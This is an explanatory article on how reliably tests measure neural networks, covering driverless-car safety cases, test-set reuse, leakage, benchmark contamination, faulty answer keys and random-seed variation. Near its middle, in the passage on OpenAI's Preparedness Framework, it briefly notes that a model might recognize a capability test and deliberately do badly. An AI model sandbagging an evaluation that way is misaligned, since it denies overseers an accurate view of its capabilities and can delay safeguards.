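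Waymo therefore needed other grounds for launching. It bases such decisions on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. After launch, it uses the crash record to check that argument. Passengers and other road users were exposed to the risk while the record accumulated, much as Littlewood and Strigini had described for systems that enter service with limited confidence.

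Waymo's record has been good so far, but it does not show that other companies' cars are safe. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for any of the other companies, because they publish little or no mileage data. Uber closed its driverless programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise closed its programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road.

Software updates raise a further problem because the formulas for *p* and *R* describe one fixed system. An update replaces that system, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free miles starts again at zero. Hardware changes have the same effect, and in October Waymo (2026) announced a new version of one of its vehicles, the Ojai. Waymo combines all versions in its results. It argues that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and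 that safety researchers often pool different makes of a technology, such as automatic emergency braking.

Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect on road safety, but it cannot show whether the latest version is as good as the one before. Separate records for each version can show this, but only after many miles. At Waymo's average rate, a version that drove 10 million miles would have about 7 injury crashes, compared with about 38 for human drivers, which would be enough to show that it was safer than they are. If the next version had 13 over the same distance, its rate would be nearly double, but if the two versions were equally safe, the newer one would still have 13 or more of the 20 crashes about 13% of the time. For new releases, Waymo relies on its safety case and on tests of each candidate version.

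### Adding what engineers already know

In 2019, Strigini returned to the problem with Zhao and other colleagues. They pointed out that mileage calculations such as RAND's ignore everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. They argued that the road test should need fewer miles if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety.

Bayesian inference can combine the two kinds of evidence. An assessor expresses her beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can honestly specify a whole distribution for a rate as low as one in 100 million miles, and a distribution chosen for convenience may add confidence that the assessor does not have.

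Conservative Bayesian inference starts from an expert's partial beliefs rather than a full prior, an approach introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the form usually used for driverless cars, in which the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is below some value *g*, and perhaps a lower limit on the rate. Of the many priors that fit such a statement, the method selects the one that yields the least confidence after the test.

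Suppose that the assessor wants to know whether a car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, *b*, and that *g* is smaller than *b*. If the car completes *n* miles without a death, the least favourable prior has probability θ exactly at *g* and the rest just above *b*. Her confidence that the car meets the human standard is then at least

θe<sup>−*gn*</sup> / (θe<sup>−*gn*</sup> + (1 − θ)e<sup>−*bn*</sup>)

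If an assessor starts 90% sure that the failure rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, she reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the same figure and compares it with RAND's 275 million.

The saving depends heavily on the starting belief. By the same formula, an assessor who starts out 50% sure needs 273 million miles, almost as many as with RAND's method. One who starts out 10% sure needs about 476 million, more than with RAND's method, and one who is already 95% sure needs no test.

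The conservative method requires much more testing if deaths occur during the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* also considers a test with 43 deaths, roughly the number expected over 5 billion miles from a car 20% safer than human drivers. Under the paper's assumptions, the conservative method then requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods, because the deaths contradict the optimistic part of the prior and the method makes the least favourable assumption about whatever the prior leaves open. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may not be independent, and finds that consecutive failures increase the required testing further. It also rejects the assumption that a driverless car's software might contain no faults, though that assumption can be plausible for a simple protection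 system.

The practical difficulty is justifying the 90%. For conventional software, an assessor might point to a simple design or a mathematical proof, though Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much good practice improves the chances of success even for such software. For a large neural network that nobody can inspect line by line, much of the prior evidence consists of scores from earlier tests, so the assessor must first establish how much she can trust those scores.

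## What goes wrong when the test data are reused, leaked or mislabelled?

A test score supports a confidence bound only if the team fixed the network before looking at the test set, kept the test answers out of training and marked the outputs correctly. Teams often break these conditions without noticing. Reusing a test set or leaking its answers usually makes a network look better than it is. Marking errors usually make it look worse, but they can also make it look better.

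### The best of many models

Suppose a team trains 100 sign classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 10,000 images. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the classifiers make their errors independently, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or about 90.75%. The extra 0.75 points come from luck and would disappear on new images. An ordinary 95% interval for the top-scoring classifier would run from about 90.2% to 91.3%, which excludes its true accuracy. With only 1,000 test images, the highest score would be about 92.4%.

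The team can correct for this if it settled on all the models before seeing any scores. The chance that at least one of *k* scores is off by more than ε is at most *k* times the limit that Hoeffding's inequality sets for a single score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the resulting bound:

P(at least one of *k* scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ gives the margin for all *k* scores at once:

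ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*))

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.0 points for 100 and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly with the number of models, *k*, because *k* appears only inside a logarithm. Instead of widening the margin, the team can choose the winner on a validation set and run only that model on the test set. But if the winner does badly and the team changes it and tests again, they are using the test set as another validation set.

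### Learning from the scores

A team usually looks at each score before deciding what to try next, so the next model can depend on the little that score reveals about the test labels. The formula for *k* models then fails if *k* counts only the models tested, because it would have to count every model the team might have built after any possible series of scores.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a competition leaderboard that shows how much reusing test data can inflate a score. The organizer hides a list of yes-or-no labels and reports how well each submission matches them. The attacker ignores the data, submits random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden labels and 500 random lists, about 250 lists would score above 50%, averaging 50.6%, and their majority vote would match about 58% of the hidden labels. The same vote would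 be right half the time on any other labels. The correction for 501 models fixed in advance would allow a margin of only 3.5 points, less than half of the actual gap of about 8 points.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that correlated the same way in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data.

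The analyst had used the held-out data only to check attributes one at a time. Some attributes passed each check because they happened to match those particular labels, and the final classifier combined these chance matches. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, in which different parts of the data take turns as the held-out set, would not have prevented this.

### Rules for safer reuse

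Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout that controls an analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares the model's scores on the training and held-out sets. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training score, which the analyst already had. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise. After a fixed number of these noisy held-out scores, the program stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that its answers reveal very little about any single held-out example.

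In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried real information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler and suits competitions, where only a team's best score matters. The program reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one percentage point, the reported score can improve only about 100 times, however many models the team submits. This limits how many different sequences of scores the team could see, and therefore how many different models it could submit in response, so the correction for a fixed list works again.

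Both guarantees hold whatever the analyst does, which makes them weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 100 submissions and 10,000 examples, the Ladder's formula guarantees the best score only to within about 15 points. Thresholdout's formula requires about 1.4 million held-out examples to give 100 answers correct to within 10 points, even with a budget of one. Thresholdout still worked in Dwork and colleagues' experiments, which used far less data than the proof requires.

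Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a platform where teams compete to build the best model for a dataset. The ranking hardly changed, but the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting, so the trial mainly shows that the Ladder does not disrupt the ranking when there is little overfitting to prevent. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can lead to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

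### How much harm reuse has done

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of two test sets that researchers had used for almost ten years to improve image classifiers. The two were CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in a thousand. The team took new pictures from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and ran a wide range of existing models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, and sampling error could explain only about one point.

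Years of test reuse do not seem to explain these drops in accuracy. If they did, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest history of test scores to learn from, but they lost the least. The models kept nearly the same order on the new tests, and each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one (1.1 for ImageNet). The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

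Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. Annotators had judged whether each picture belonged to its class, and the share who said yes strongly affected the scores. The researchers assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures:

| Pictures chosen | Average share of annotators who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
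|---|---|---|
| To match the shares in the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From those with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| With the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

Even the first version was a poor match. The researchers had estimated each share from about ten annotators, so some pictures had a high measured share by luck and were harder than they seemed. When Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Reuse might account for some of the rest. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison could not detect a loss that was the same for every model.

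Reuse did so little damage partly because image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found. The 100 sign classifiers were an extreme case because their errors were independent. If their results on each image had a correlation of 0.75, luck would add only about 0.4 points to the best score, instead of 0.75 points. Blum and Hardt also suggest that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old best are already following the Ladder's rule.

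Kaggle competitions provide evidence from many more kinds of data. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, which determines the scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In 33 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the public and private scores agreed closely across all submissions. In the remaining one, the organizers had not split the data at random.

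Among the top tenth of submissions, the largest gaps occurred where the test set was very small or effectively so. One competition had only 90 public test examples. Another had about 4,000 recordings, but they came from just seven people. In the four most popular competitions, the gaps among top submissions were at most about 1 point. Some were still larger than chance would explain, especially among the best submissions, so contestants probably overfit slightly.

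In a 2014 Kaggle competition to detect the Higgs boson, contestants knew that hidden data would decide the prize, which gave them a reason not to tune their models to the public score. One team still adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise that score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), it led the public ranking but finished eighth on the hidden data. A company that reports its own benchmark scores may never have its model tested on hidden data.

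### Choosing which score to publish

Selection can also happen on a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how these votes determine each model's Elo score, a rating best known from chess. New prompts keep arriving, so developers cannot just train a model to memorize a fixed test set.

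*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that lead wins about 64% of comparisons. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own to the real leaderboard and gained an advantage even when the versions were identical.

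If the versions are identical, the whole advantage is luck, and scoring the chosen version only on votes cast after its release would remove that advantage. But luck probably explains little of a 100-point gain. With 3,000 votes per version, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of ten would gain about 10 points. A much larger gain requires versions that users like to different degrees. The winner's higher score then mostly reflects users' preferences, but the ranking still compares one company's best of ten versions with another company's only version.

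### Leaked answers

Leakage means that the network receives information about the test answers that it will not have in use. It can produce a false result even if the team does not look at the test scores until the end.

The most obvious way for test data to leak into training is duplication. Suppose that a fifth of the test photographs also appear in the training set, and that the network has memorized them. If its accuracy on new photographs is 80%, its test score will be 84%. Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If a team shuffles the video frames from a drive before splitting them, the training set will contain frames taken a fraction of a second before or after those in the test set. Putting each drive entirely in one set or the other prevents this.

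Test data can also leak into training while a team prepares the data. A team that picks the most useful attributes from the full dataset before splitting it has used the test labels, much as the analyst in Dwork and colleagues' experiment did. Filling in missing values or rescaling measurements with averages from the full dataset is usually less harmful, but it still lets the test examples influence training.

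Finally, an attribute can encode the answer. A model that diagnoses high blood pressure from medical records will appear very accurate if the records list blood-pressure drugs, because doctors prescribe those after making the diagnosis. Splitting the data correctly does not help, since the drugs appear in both the training and test sets. Somebody has to check whether each attribute would be available when the model makes its prediction.

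Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from many fields that had found leakage and related errors in published research. The reviews found problems in all 62 radiology papers they covered, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 11 of 58 in software engineering. Peer review therefore often misses leakage, even in fields where wrong predictions could harm patients. The proportions cannot be used to estimate how common leakage is in science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors.

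### Contamination of language models

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks and their solutions are public. Removing exact copies of test problems from the training text is not enough to prevent leakage, because a discussion of a problem can reveal its answer.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence of contamination in a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each task comes from a real fault in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name, though the description did not. In its written reasoning,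 the model mentioned the setting and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, in up to 15 rounds, for memorised details of each task. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some official solutions or descriptions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the official solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a further model to check for this in the strongest cases.

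This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. The 31 suspicious tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, contamination added about 6 points to its score, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. The true effect could be smaller, because the model may have worked out some of these solutions, or larger, because memory may also have helped with the other tasks.

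### Wrong labels

Wrong labels in the test set can distort the score even if the team has split the data perfectly and used the test set only once. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to pick out doubtful labels in ten widely used test sets, and people then checked them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average.

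If 3.3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect classifier will usually score about 96.7%, and a classifier with a true error rate of 1% will have a measured error rate of about 4.3%. These errors matter little when choosing between two models if they affect both equally, and Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the rankings unchanged. Safety claims are affected much more, because a test with this many wrong labels cannot show that a network fails on fewer than 3% of inputs, however many examples the test contains.

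Wrong labels can also raise a score. If the same annotators labelled the training and test sets and regularly confused two similar signs, the network would learn the confusion and its wrong answers would be marked correct. Teams are unlikely to notice this because they tend to recheck only the labels that differed from the network's output, so they correct the errors that lowered the score and miss those that raised it.

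### Faulty tests for programming tasks

Programming benchmarks use software tests to judge whether a program is correct. A correct program may fail because it differs from the one the tests' author had in mind, or a wrong program may pass because the tests don't check enough.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one task's tests covered three faults, but its description covered only one of them.

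OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could pass them without luck or inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Contamination makes this worse, because a model that has seen the official solution may know the required function name. A higher score at the top of the ranking could therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming. The audit would also have missed most overly lenient tests, because models tend to pass them.

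OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

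The engineers in this audit named tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the agents' figure of 4.1%. The best score also suggests that many broken tasks were passable. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved all the others and none of the broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it would have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether because the tests were lenient, the model guessed the missing requirements or it had seen the answers.

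The net effect on the score is hard to work out, because the model was wrongly failed on some tasks and wrongly passed on others. These errors partly cancel out in the average, so even a score that is about right could give credit for the wrong tasks.

### An answer key with errors in 42% of problems

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

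Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest level, 19 of the original 50 problems were corrected or removed. The original reviewers missed these errors, probably because checking such a problem properly can take nearly as long as solving it.

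Wrong answers in the key mostly lower scores, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news aggregator backlist, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. A low score on the original version therefore underestimated the models.

Keeping most FrontierMath problems private makes accidental contamination less likely. However, OpenAI commissioned 300 of them and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, has access to their statements and solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on them. Epoch can look for signs of training by comparing how OpenAI's models score on the holdout set and on the problems OpenAI can access, but with 50 holdout problems it could detect only a large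 difference.

Whether an inflated or a deflated score is more dangerous depends on the purpose of the test. For a network that reads road signs, the main danger is a score that is too high, because the team may put an unsafe car on the road. A score that is too low is more dangerous when a developer is testing whether a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses coding results this way under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A test that wrongly rejects correct programs could delay the safeguards, as could a model that recognized the test and deliberately did badly.

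## Does training and testing again make the result more reliable?

Testing a network again on new examples makes the estimate of its error rate more precise. Training again produces a different network, and the old test results do not apply to it. Fifty rounds of testing may therefore give a team a precise error estimate for one network or a rough estimate for each of fifty networks, depending on whether the team retrained before each test.

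Running a network with fixed weights on the same test set again adds no information, because it gives the same answers. Ten thousand new images would double the sign classifier's test sample and narrow the confidence interval by about 30%.

Retraining changes the network because training uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and shuffle the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these random numbers, so the same program and data produce different weights with a different seed. Teams also add the failures they find to the training data and retrain.

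| What the team does | What it learns about the training procedure | What it learns about the network it will ship |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the same network on new examples | Little, because one network is a single result of the procedure | A more precise error rate |
| Retrains with another random seed | How much the results vary by chance | Whether behaviour outside the test could easily have come out differently |
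| Adds failures to the training data and retrains | Whether more data of that kind helps | Nothing, until the new network has run on examples the team has not used |

### Are some random seeds better than others?

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Its accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a difference that many computer vision researchers would accept as a real improvement. He concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

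Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether lucky seeds produce better networks. He trained a similar classifier 60,000 times with the same settings. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and some seeds scored above 95%. He then split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves to see whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter on the first half was only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average there.

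The reason is that fully trained networks make almost independent errors. For example, 36.2% of Jordan's networks classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. A test score therefore behaves like the average of many separate coin tosses, each with its own bias. If a share ε<sub>*i*</sub> of the training runs gets picture *i* wrong, the variance of the score on *n* pictures is

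(1/*n*²) Σ ε<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − ε<sub>*i*</sub>)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. From the small excess, he estimated that the networks' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.033 points. Choosing the seed that scored 95% would have barely improved accuracy on new pictures, much like choosing the top scorer among the 100 equally good sign classifiers.

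Some training procedures do produce better and worse networks. When Jordan stopped training after four passes through the data, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points. It was 2.08 points for BERT-large, a language model that he fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) 1,000 times, and 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, advises researchers to tune the seed like any other setting. This is good advice for a procedure as unstable as BERT-large's, but it would have been useless for Jordan's fully trained image classifiers. A team can find out whether tuning the seed would help by repeating the split test with its own networks.

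### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports much larger effects of the seed. Underspecification means that many networks with equal test scores behave differently on other inputs. To detect it, the researchers trained the same design on the same data several times, changing only the seed. They checked that the networks scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, then ran each one on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure. A mismatch between the training data and the new inputs could explain an equal loss of accuracy in every network, but large differences between the networks would mean that the training data had not determined the behaviour.

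For image classifiers, the stress tests included heavily corrupted copies of the ImageNet test pictures and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard design, and 30 of BiT, a larger network first trained on a separate image collection. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets.

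| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied more than ten times as much across seeds on pixelated pictures as on the ordinary test. A network's ordinary score was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted pictures. BiT was far more accurate on all of them, but on some its accuracy still depended heavily on the seed.

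The medical evidence is more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal photographs taken with four types of camera. The networks' scores varied more on 287 photographs from a fifth type than on the ordinary test set of 3,712. Scores vary more on smaller test sets, but the researchers judged that sample size did not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the networks also gave similarly reliable probabilities of disease for the four familiar cameras, but differed in reliability for the fifth.

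D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to recognize skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. They shuffled the skin-type labels to estimate how much variation chance would produce in groups of the same size. The variation was larger than chance would easily explain for type IV (798 images, *p* = 0.03) but not for types II, III or V. With four groups, chance alone would give at least one *p*-value this low about 11% of the time. They describe the result as exploratory, and it is weak evidence by itself.

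The effect was clearer in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested these versions on sentences designed to reveal gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

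These results are compatible with Jordan's, because his main experiment used test pictures that resembled the training pictures, while the stress tests used inputs that did not. D'Amour and colleagues also found that chance could explain the variation between seeds on the ordinary ImageNet test, but not on ObjectNet. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the true standard deviation of their accuracy at 0.034 points on the ordinary test and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. He wrote that nobody knew why the variation appears when the test inputs differ from the training data.

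D'Amour and colleagues suggest that the training data may not contain enough information to favour one solution over another. For example, one sign classifier might rely mostly on colour and another on shape. Both would do well in daylight, but the first could fail under orange street lamps. Their ordinary test scores would still be valid for daylight photographs. But the team would learn little about one network by stress-testing the other, so it has to repeat its stress tests whenever it retrains.

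### Is one method better than another?

Seeds also matter when researchers claim that a new training method beats an old one. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated such comparisons in medical imaging. They started from the usual standard error of the difference between two scores, SE, and added the variation between seeds for each method, δ<sub>A</sub> and δ<sub>B</sub>:

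SE<sub>total</sub>² = SE² + δ<sub>A</sub>² + δ<sub>B</sub>²

A larger test set reduces the variation due to the choice of test cases, but not the variation between training seeds. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points. A method with a 1-point lead would then have about a 24% chance of being no better than its rival, even with an unlimited test set. Sanchez and colleagues concluded that a claim of superiority needs a lead of more than about 3 points to keep this risk below 5%. For classifiers tested on fewer than 300 cases, even a 6-point lead was not enough.

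These thresholds may be too strict. The 1-point figure comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, and Jordan proved that variation between seeds on a limited test set overestimates, on average, the variation in true accuracy. The calculation may therefore count some chance variation twice. Sanchez and colleagues themselves expect less variation with larger datasets.

A hospital choosing between two finished networks can run both on the same patients and compare the results. It does not need the extra terms, because it will install one of those networks, not the method that produced it.

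### Fine-tuned language models

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026) spent weeks trying to improve a language model's reasoning in Greek before they discovered how much the seed mattered. They fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the training data or method, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

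They calculated how many training runs per method would reliably detect a true difference Δ when the standard deviation between seeds is σ:

*n* ≈ 2((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)²

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With σ at 4.4 points, the team would have needed about 11 runs per method to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but it didn't have the resources for either. Three runs also give a very poor estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

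Other results were much more stable. All three models reasoned in Greek, which the original model never did, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Because the seed made some findings unreliable but hardly affected others, a team needs to measure the variation separately for each property it cares about.

Speech recognition models show the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs as the image classifiers. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six versions of a speech model that differed only in their seeds had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on recordings like those in training. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points.

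Pre-training, when a language model first learns from a large collection of text, may be less sensitive to the random seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found the results largely stable, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models became more alike across seeds late in training, while those of smaller models did not. The Greek results show that a large model can still vary considerably after fine-tuning.

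### Training on the failures

Suppose the sign classifier misclassifies 100 of 10,000 test images, and the team tries the obvious fix of adding those 100 to the training data and training a new network. If the team then tests the new network on the same 10,000 images, its score may approach 100% even if it is no better on new signs than the old one.

Removing the 100 images from the test does not solve the problem. The old network classified the other 9,900 correctly, so they are easier than average. Since networks trained on similar data share many errors, a new network with the same true accuracy of 99% would probably score above 99% on them.

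Retraining can also cause new failures. It usually changes weights throughout the network, whereas a programmer can often repair one function without changing the rest of the code. A reliability growth model would not reveal the new failures if the total failure rate kept falling.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a "negative flip" as an input that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. The paper compares two ImageNet classifiers with the same design and the same accuracy, 78.3%, but different starting weights. The two differed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct about as many.

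More training data reduces negative flips but does not eliminate them. When Yan and colleagues doubled the data, the error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified, so the new network must have corrected about 8.9%. Starting from the old network's weights did not prevent negative flips either.

Teaching a network new categories can also affect how it classifies the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) describes an ImageNet experiment in which the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32% after an update, but 6.14% of the images in those categories went from being classified correctly to incorrectly.

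### When accuracy rises from 95% to 96%

Suppose an updated sign classifier raises accuracy from 95% to 96% on 10,000 fresh test images, and 2% of the images become newly wrong:

| | New network right | New network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old network wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update corrected 300 errors and introduced 200, so half of the new network's errors are on images that the old one got right. Those 200 errors are fewer than the 380 expected if the two networks' errors were unrelated (4% of the 9,500 images that the old network got right).

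The improvement is almost certainly real. If the networks were equally accurate, the 500 changed results would split roughly evenly, and the difference between corrections and new errors would have a standard deviation of about 22. The actual difference is 100. At the same rates, a test with only 1,000 images would show 30 corrections and 20 new errors, a difference that could easily be luck.

The team still has to look at the 200 newly wrong images before it installs the update, because they may include many stop signs. It cannot rely on software to predict which images the update will newly get wrong, as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found for language models.

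Training can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on examples that the old one had classified correctly. For two networks with the same design and data, this cut the share of newly wrong images from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. The method worked less well in the experiment with twice the data. The share of newly wrong images fell from 3.98% to 2.85%, and the new network lost about a fifth of its improvement in accuracy. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks reduced both negative flips and the overall error rate, but required running all 16.

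### Making repetition informative

A team should choose its stress tests, and the scores needed to pass them, before it starts training. Otherwise it may keep only the tests its network happens to pass. It should then train with several seeds and report the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the scores, as Picard recommends. For a safety-critical network, the minimum matters most because it shows how badly an apparently normal training run can turn out.

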